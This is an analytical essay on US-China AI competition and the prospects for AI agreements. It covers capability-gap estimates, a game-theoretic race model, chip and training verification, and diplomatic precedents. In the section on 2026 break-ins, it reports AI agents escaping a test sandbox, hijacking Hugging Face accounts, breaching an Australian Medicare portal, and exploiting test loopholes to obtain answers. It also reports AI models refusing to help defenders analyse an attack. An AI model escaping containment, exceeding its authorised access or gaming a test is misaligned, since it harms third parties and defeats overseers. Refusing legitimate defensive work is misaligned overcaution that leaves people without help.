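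In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some analysts concluded that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest American models in one test of website coding, and that Washington had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

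*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models in early cyber tests. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and guessed six.

Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* takes its 6 percent figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, and compares it with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

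A percentage can make the gap look small when a test is too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On a harder test, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the scores were 21.4 and 57.2. Any average depends heavily on the mix of tests. It can also depend on who picks them. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

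The US lead in mid-2026 is most likely four to eight months, although Chinese models are level or ahead on a few tasks. But the two governments may believe different figures, which can be enough to prevent a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rivals can fail to settle when they disagree about their relative strength. If Beijing thinks it is 3 percent behind and Washington thinks it is eight months ahead, each will expect the other to make the larger concession.

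Today's gap also doesn't show what would happen if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) treats this as the more important question. It separates what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If much of China's progress comes from American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, but if little of it does, China would keep catching up.

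There is some evidence that China depends on American technology. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House accuses Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of misusing American models and of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. These accusations come from a rival government and are not proof, and nobody has published a good estimate of how fast China would advance alone.

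### Who would gain more?

Even if a deal would make both countries safer, a government may reject it because its rival would gain more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that the concern is strongest when one state could use its gains to attack the other. If war would be too damaging to be a realistic option, a state has less reason to object to a rival gaining more.

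AI often meets Powell's condition because models like Claude Mythos are useful for attack as well as defense. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, but that their interests diverge over the wide range of outcomes short of catastrophe, where AI shifts wealth and power between them.

Relative gains matter less when a safety method does little to improve performance. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) suggests that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The United States made a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain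 without revealing weapons secrets.

A country with a comfortable lead can easily make this kind of gift, but even the 2 percent could cause an argument between countries that are almost level. The United States may not always be the giver, because its lead in safety testing is "far from guaranteed", according to the Carnegie analysis.

The country that is behind in AI worries more about terms that would last. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI. That treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states, including China, and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Beijing would almost certainly reject an AI version that gave only the United States privileged status. It might accept one that included China, because both countries would then benefit from keeping dangerous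 models away from everyone else, but Washington would first have to treat China as a near-equal.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Two governments could agree on a fair division of the gains and still fail to make a deal, because each doubts that the other will honor it later. Fearon called this a commitment problem. A country may intend to keep its promise now but have good reason to break it once it is stronger, and no world court can make it comply. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger is greatest when a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

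Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries can share benefits worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they race, they waste 10 each year, leaving 70 for the leader and 20 for the follower. Both could get more by cooperating. But if the leader pauses, the follower catches up and can demand 70 of next year's 100.

| | Leader this year | Leader next year | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
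| Race | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Pause, and the follower catches up fast | At most 100 | 30 | At most 130 |
| Pause, and the follower catches up slowly | At most 100 | 50 | At most 150 |

In the second case, the leader refuses even if the follower gives up everything this year. The follower could promise to take less next year, but would have little reason to keep that promise once it was strong enough to demand more. In the third case, a deal is possible because the balance changes more slowly.

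The example suggests that the speed of change can matter as much as the size of the lead. AI may shift power unusually fast. A follower might copy the leader's methods within months, or a leader whose AI systems could do AI research might pull far ahead. If the leader does pull ahead, the follower faces a similar problem, because it may doubt that a much stronger leader would keep promises made today.

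Longer agreements can be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon points out that governments bargain harder when they expect to live with the terms for a long time. An agreement that fixed each country's share of computing power for 20 years would give both governments reason to hold out for better terms. Slightly unfair terms would matter less in a one-year agreement, but it would also give companies less reason to change their plans.

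### A model of two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013, uses a mathematical model to show why a close race can be dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe, so if the winner's *s* is 0.3, there is a 70 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

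A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected score of about *s* − *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will stay behind only if *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

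**s ≤ d ÷ e**

The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger or the teams are less hostile. If the teams are exactly level, *d* is 0, and neither can take any precautions without risking falling behind.

The most surprising result concerns information. Suppose the two teams have maximum enmity and their capabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the lead:

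| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either capability | 50% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.1 | 90% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.5 | 50% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.9 | 10% |
| Both capabilities, averaged over all possible leads | 67% |

When capabilities are random, letting teams know each other's capabilities raises the average risk, because close races are more common than lopsided ones and teams in a close race learn that they could win by cutting a few corners on safety. Teams with a very large lead learn that they don't need to do this, so publishing the capability gap would not always be harmful. News like Kimi K3's release is worrying because American companies learn from it that a rival is close.

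These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, the winner takes everything, each team chooses its safety level only once, and every precaution slows a team down. Real companies release a new model every few months and can change their safety level over time, and some safety methods also improve performance. The model's results are less pessimistic when skill matters much more than risk-taking.

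Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also assume the teams cannot make a binding agreement. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which gives it an expected score of 0.2 and the follower 0.1. If both could bind themselves to take every precaution, the leader would still win, and the scores would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. To reach that result, each team needs to know how careful the other is being, which is different from knowing how capable it is.

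### Should Washington extend its lead first?

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a larger American lead would make a real agreement more likely. He doubts that Beijing will accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up, so he wants tighter export controls and talks confined to safety. He estimates that this could extend the lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. Beijing might then welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on American AI, and it would be more likely to comply because it would fear that a much stronger rival would detect violations and retaliate.

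McGuire's plan would require a very large lead. He says that AI models' cyber abilities double every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead is four times as capable, and one 24 months ahead is 64 times as capable. By the end of July, McGuire still put China six to eight months behind, so the gap had not begun to widen. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was also asking for tighter controls that month.

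The race model gives McGuire some support, because a team with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But his plan better explains why China would sign than why the United States would. A country two years ahead would have less reason than before to accept even modest limits. Unless Congress or the public demanded restraint, the US government might want to keep its larger lead.

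Brundage and Werner doubt that the American lead can last. They think export controls have slowed China but won't stop it from eventually getting very powerful AI. They also warn that Beijing might cut corners on safety, or even go to war, if it came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's survival. McGuire could reply that the lead needs to last only long enough to negotiate an agreement. But if China accepted terms while it was behind, it would probably want to change them after catching up.

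Some American hawks on China now think that the country leading in AI may need an agreement with its rival in order to slow down. One is Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst who wants the US government to have time to test dangerous models thoroughly before release. China could use that delay to catch up. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that Harris sees only two solutions, a verifiable treaty or covert action to disrupt China's AI development, and now thinks a treaty has to be considered.

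Paul Triolo's proposal depends less on who is ahead. He wants the AI Dialogue to become a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors, as quoted by Brookings. Most of these rules would restrict how countries use AI but leave them free to keep improving it, so China would not have to accept second place. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much to expect from the next stage of talks.

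### The comparison with nuclear weapons

China's nuclear policy is a reason to doubt that it will accept limits on AI while it is behind. McGuire notes that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. When the Trump administration wanted China to join nuclear talks in 2020, Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China has expanded its own arsenal quickly since then. If Beijing thinks about AI the same way, it will delay accepting limits until it has nearly caught up.

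The Soviet-American record suggests that parity matters more for some agreements than for others. In 1963, when the United States had roughly six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They did not limit their long-range missiles until SALT I in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. The Cuban missile crisis also helped bring about the 1963 agreements, so the imbalance was not the only influence.

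China was several months behind the United States in AI when it accepted the Lima pledge and the incident channel, neither of which limits what it can build. A gap of that size therefore doesn't prevent modest agreements. These cases don't show whether China would accept larger ones at parity, because it has not caught up.

Progress toward parity may also be harder to recognize in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more. Nobody has identified a level of AI at which a government could feel equally secure, so a country that waits to catch up before negotiating might wait indefinitely.

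### What could each country check?

Verification can make a deal possible by giving each country time to respond to cheating. Suppose both agree to pause, but one secretly continues and the other finds out after three months. A cheater that began eight months behind is still five months behind, but one that began one month behind is now two months ahead. A large lead therefore lets the leader tolerate slow or imperfect inspections, while nearly equal rivals need to detect cheating quickly. The follower has no such protection, because a leader that cheats for three months extends its lead.

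Some physical facts can be verified, so McGuire goes too far in saying that any agreement now would be impossible to verify. The claim is much closer to the truth for what happens inside a training run.

Chips are the easiest place to start. The most advanced ones come from very few factories, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they find. A chip can also help show its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. This method requires tamper-resistant chips and doesn't help with chips outside the system. The White House's account of Kimi K3 shows why inspectors would also have to count chips outside China.

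Satell
ite images can show large data centers by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. They are less useful for smaller sites, and they cannot show whether a site's chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Inspectors would need the developer's help or data from the chips to check the training itself. In 2023 the American researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account. The United States and China have no such system in operation. A limit on large training runs would also not cover improvements from distillation or better methods.

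Finished models are easier to test when developers publish them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission or a visit to Beijing. Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models. The United States therefore has a way to verify that China lacks, but only for models that Chinese companies choose to release.

A deal also needs verification for political reasons. An American president who can show senators how inspectors would catch cheating does not have to persuade them to trust Beijing. Beijing will probably resist letting inspectors into its laboratories, so methods that reveal little, such as confirming a chip's rough location, are more promising politically than those that open a company's training records. Harris, who wants a verifiable treaty, admits that verification would be "very hard".

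Rivals can work on these methods before they agree on limits. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power and recommend the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an example. In it, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground tests in 1974, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because of doubts about verification. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990, after the two governments added stronger rules for checking compliance.

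## Do AI accidents make agreement easier?

An accident can change a government's concerns within a day, whereas verification methods take years to develop. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm or alarm that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Such an event can open one of John Kingdon's policy windows. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied many such events, from oil spills to terrorist attacks.

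### When a disaster changes policy

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes a potential focusing event as a rare, harmful event that is concentrated in one place or community and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. An event that only suggests greater harm to come can also qualify. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much it mattered until later. He looks for effects over about two years, though sometimes there are none.

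His cases suggest that policy is more likely to change when the harm is visible, the cause seems clear and somebody already has a proposal. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 covered Alaskan birds and beaches in oil. Environmental groups cited it by name in Congress, while the oil industry tried to talk about spills in general. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant melted some of a reactor's fuel but did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry could present it as proof that the backup systems worked.

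People often dispute what caused a disaster. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games and lax parents, among other things. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it clearly had the power to provide. Birkland used to think that disasters made their causes clear, but he now doubts it. He adds that some ambiguity can help, because it leaves room for compromise.

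After a crisis, governments act fastest on proposals that already exist. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004.

In all these cases, one government was responding to an event at home. An agreement between rivals needs an event that affects both governments. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to widen or contain the argument over such events, and each government has its own groups doing this.

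### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known example of a scare that helped rivals agree. It began with a deliberate Soviet decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but accidents made it more dangerous. At its height, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

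| Agreement | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The United States proposed faster communication in April 1962 | Both countries signed in June 1963 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks began in 1958, and a Western draft was ready in August 1962 | The Soviet Union accepted similar terms in July 1963 |

The crisis helped the hotline most by showing why leaders needed one. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. Partly to save time, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce that he was removing the missiles. American diplomats revived their earlier proposal that December, and this time the Soviet Union took it up.

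The test ban depended more on earlier work. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test proved far more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. The next month India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, but formal talks did not begin until 1958. They stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a partial ban that needed no inspections. Moscow rejected it because it allowed underground tests.

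After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted progress on a test ban, but they kept arguing about inspections through the winter. They later set that dispute aside and returned to a partial ban, and negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. If the crisis had come in 1957, Eisenhower might have been just as frightened, but he would have had no draft of a partial ban to use. The crisis was also not the only reason Moscow's position changed, since fallout worried people in many countries and Khrushchev was quarreling with China.

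### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered several computer systems without the owners' permission. In July, Hugging Face, an American company whose website lets developers share AI models, reported an attack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agent was its own. It had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the answer to an internal test.

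OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

In June another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had been using an internal model to study public spending on medicine. Australian officials said the breach exposed no personal records, but OpenAI took nearly three months to tell them about it, according to International Business Times' *An OpenAI Agent Broke Into An Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

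Chinese models can misbehave too. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that an American security company found Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploiting a loophole in its test environment. She also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy".

By Birkland's standards, the two OpenAI break-ins were weak focusing events. Like Three Mile Island, they did little damage the public could see. People knew which company was responsible but disagreed about the remedy.

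### Did the accidents lead to the talks?

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which the break-ins frightened the two governments into talking.

| Date in 2026 | Accidents | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face, but the public does not know | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role in the July break-in | Reuters reports plans for talks in September |
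| 20 September | | Bessent proposes the incident channel |
| 24 September | The Medicare break-in is front-page news | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |

*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) shows that the talks were already in preparation when OpenAI made its admission. The Medicare news came too late to explain Scott Bessent's proposal, but the Hugging Face case could have influenced what he proposed. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that American officials planned to raise the misuse of AI agents and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But on 17 July, before OpenAI's role was public, Xi Jinping had already called for early warning and emergency response systems.

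When Bessent announced the proposal, he spoke of "common threats" and said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not name an accident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also mentions no particular case in its summary of the two governments' statements after the summit.

Bessent was more specific in October, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). He described an incident in which Kimi, Moonshot's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said it had helped the Chinese realize how powerful the technology was. This is the clearest case of an American official crediting a particular incident with changing Beijing's view, but it is only an American account of what Chinese officials thought. Beijing may have drawn a different lesson, because a model that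 sends data to a foreign company shows poor control more than great power.

Chinese experts openly cited the Hugging Face break-in. Xiao used it on 3 September to argue for sustained communication between the two countries. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, also called for cooperation on monitoring and responding to risks, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). These sources are scholars and state media, and it is hard to find a Chinese official who publicly gave the break-in as a reason for talks.

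Some of this commentary exaggerated China's role. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The company's security team had already contained the intrusion by then, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*, but Yang writes that Chinese technology "ultimately neutralized" the incident.

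The leaders had already approved the talks, so the accidents seem to have helped justify them more than prompt them. The accidents may also have made an incident channel seem more urgent than other proposals, but no public record of the negotiations shows this.

### How an accident can make agreement harder

The Hugging Face case also gave people in both countries new arguments for competing. A Chinese commentator told Global Times that it exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the case raised fears in the United States that safety restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. An American company could respond to those fears by loosening its safeguards.

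Even offering talks can look like weakness. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. A Chinese official who believes this has a reason to wait for a better offer.

According to Thorbecke, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that concerned American companies, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. An accident in a more advanced American laboratory might therefore leave China wanting to catch up.

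Accidents involving Chinese models can have a similar effect in Washington. In the October interview that Brown reported, Bessent said many Chinese models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones but came "without guardrails" and could go anywhere in the world. If criminals used one in a serious attack, he could cite the attack as a reason to talk to Beijing, while China hawks could cite it as a reason to restrict Chinese models and protect the American lead. Reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models had already appeared in July, after the release of Kimi K3.

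Both governments have also used security fears to justify acting alone. Xiao describes how a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. By November, two Chinese ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because AI might escape human control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Those controls could leave the two countries sharing less.

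Companies and governments may also hide accidents. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's defense minister, but it did not notify officials until nine days later, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Knew of Medicare Breach When Altman Met Australian Minister* (2026). Australia is a close American ally, so a company would probably be even slower to admit a break-in at a Chinese ministry.

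An admission may not help if the other side doesn't believe it. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Beijing rejected the explanation and suspended talks on arms control, military contacts and human rights. Thorbecke recalls that Chinese officials declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023. An AI break-in would be easier to deny than a bombing. It would also be harder to explain, because the operators may not know why their agent broke in.

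### Which kind of accident helps most?

Much depends on who suffers and whether either government has to accept blame.

| Event | Past example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Accident inside one country | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mainly an American argument about nuclear safety |
| One rival harms the other by mistake | Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999 | China suspended several sets of talks |
| Harm spreads to many countries | Chernobyl, 1986 | A convention on reporting nuclear accidents |
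| A third party attacks | Hijackings of American and Cuban aircraft | An agreement between the United States and Cuba in 1973 |

An AI accident inside one country gives its government a reason to act at home but does not directly harm its rival. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing would probably tighten its own rules and might keep the details secret. American officials could even see the setback as an advantage for the United States.

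An accident that harms another country makes the danger much harder to ignore, but it also gives that country someone to blame. Chernobyl helped produce an agreement partly because radiation spread across Europe and nobody had reason to think the Soviet Union had intended it. Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors, and both superpowers signed it. Negotiators could work from voluntary reporting guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. An AI accident that harmed only China and came from an American company would look more like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake and many in China believed was deliberate.

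Cooperation is easiest when the incident is misuse by a third party. Both governments can see themselves as victims, neither has to admit losing control of its own system, and they can act against criminals without limiting what their companies build. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In The Wire China in June, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper called open-weight models a practical starting point for cooperation because anyone can inspect them. For example, American investigators could study a Chinese model that criminals had used.

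The United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations when they made the hijacking agreement, but both wanted to stop hijackers, so each promised to prosecute them or send them back. In October 1976 Cuban exiles bombed a Cuban airliner and killed 73 people. Fidel Castro blamed the CIA and announced that Cuba would end the agreement. The main weakness of this approach is that a third party's attack helps only while each government believes the other was not behind it. That belief would be difficult to maintain with AI, because states sometimes use criminal hackers and criminals can imitate states.

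These cases are too few, and too different, to show how often accidents lead to agreements. They are also famous partly because something followed, while people have forgotten many accidents that changed nothing. If rivals reached some modest agreement in half of all two-year periods, regardless of accidents, an agreement would follow at least three out of four accidents about 31 percent of the time by chance (5 ÷ 16). The 2026 cases are also hard to interpret because Claude Mythos, three summits and an extension of the trade truce all came within eight months of one another. By Birkland's two-year measure, no one can judge the effects of the Hugging Face break-in before mid-2028.

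## How do trade, chips and Taiwan affect AI talks, and what survives a rupture?

AI talks can stop because of events unrelated to AI. The United States and China also quarrel over Taiwan, tariffs and chips, and Beijing has often protested actions on one subject by suspending talks on another.

### What China suspended in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. The island governs itself, but Beijing claims it and objects to visits that look like official recognition. On 5 August, China canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

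None of the eight subjects had much to do with Pelosi, and trade talks were not among them. Washington wanted Chinese help on several, such as drugs, so suspending those hurt the United States and did little immediate harm to China.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to revive several of the talks in November 2022, but the military talks were not revived until the two leaders met again a year later. The Pentagon gave the dates of the first two military meetings in a 2024 statement.

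| Talks | Restart | Months after August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Leaders agreed in November 2022 | 3 |
| Defense policy | January 2024 | 17 |
| Safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 |

In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, Beijing similarly suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China did not formally suspend the AI talks, but the dispute can't have helped officials trying to arrange a second round.

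Taiwan doesn't always have this effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. China sanctioned American defense companies and ran military exercises around Taiwan, but the trade truce held and the leaders met the following May.

### The balloon and the unanswered call

In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The US government said it was spying, while the Chinese government called it a civilian weather balloon. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing that he had hoped would improve relations, and on 4 February an American fighter jet shot the balloon down.

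Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the Defense Telephone Link, a line for military crises. Wei declined. China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, AP reported.

Under a 2008 agreement, one government uses the telephone link to request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the phone in China "just rang", a former Pentagon adviser told AP, and officials did not speak for about 24 hours. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the United States, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but if an American raised anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing followed.

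AP gives two reasons for this. China's political leaders decide slowly and collectively, so its generals cannot negotiate in real time. The leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation.

Both reasons could weaken the incident channel. Beijing distrusts the kind of call that would explain an AI agent's break-in as unintended, and an agent could do a lot of damage in 48 hours. But a warning can be useful even if nobody replies, so the channel might work better if it only required the other side to receive messages.

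### The cyber agreement of 2015

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is the closest precedent for a US-China promise about how they behave in computer networks. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs and trade secrets for Chinese companies, and in May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and stealing trade secrets.

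On 1 April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of people or companies involved in serious hacking. That summer, shortly before Xi's first state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to use it against Chinese targets. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, write that the sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. China also reportedly arrested a few hackers at Washington's request.

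On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to help its companies. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, note that China seemed to accept for the first time the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial gain. The two governments also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. A senior-level dialogue would review those responses twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

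By mid-October the United States had not imposed sanctions on anyone under the April order. The threat had been enough to get a promise.

### Did commercial hacking fall?

The hacking did fall, but the decline started before the agreement. FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

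FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi's announcement. Hacking dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing discoveries. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

The decline began before the agreement, at about the time of the indictments, which is evidence that the agreement was not the main cause. American pressure could still have been, but Xi was also tightening control over the military's hackers in those years, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the drop may have occurred because the hackers had become harder to detect. Thirteen groups still broke into American, European or Japanese companies in the nine months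 after the agreement.

China also made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same wording.

### Why the cyber agreement weakened

In October 2017, during Donald Trump's first year in office, American and Chinese officials reaffirmed the pledge. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was violating it but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters.

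Outside experts disagreed about how clear the violations were. In April 2018, an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms. Later that year, an Australian institute judged that China had clearly or probably broken its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany, according to Segal.

This argument was hard to settle because the wording made a violation depend on the hacker's intent, and many technologies have both military and commercial uses. FireEye described a group that collected files about navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Those files could have helped a Chinese company, the Chinese military or both. Burke (2021) points out in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that Obama and Xi never said where they drew the line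 between the two kinds of spying.

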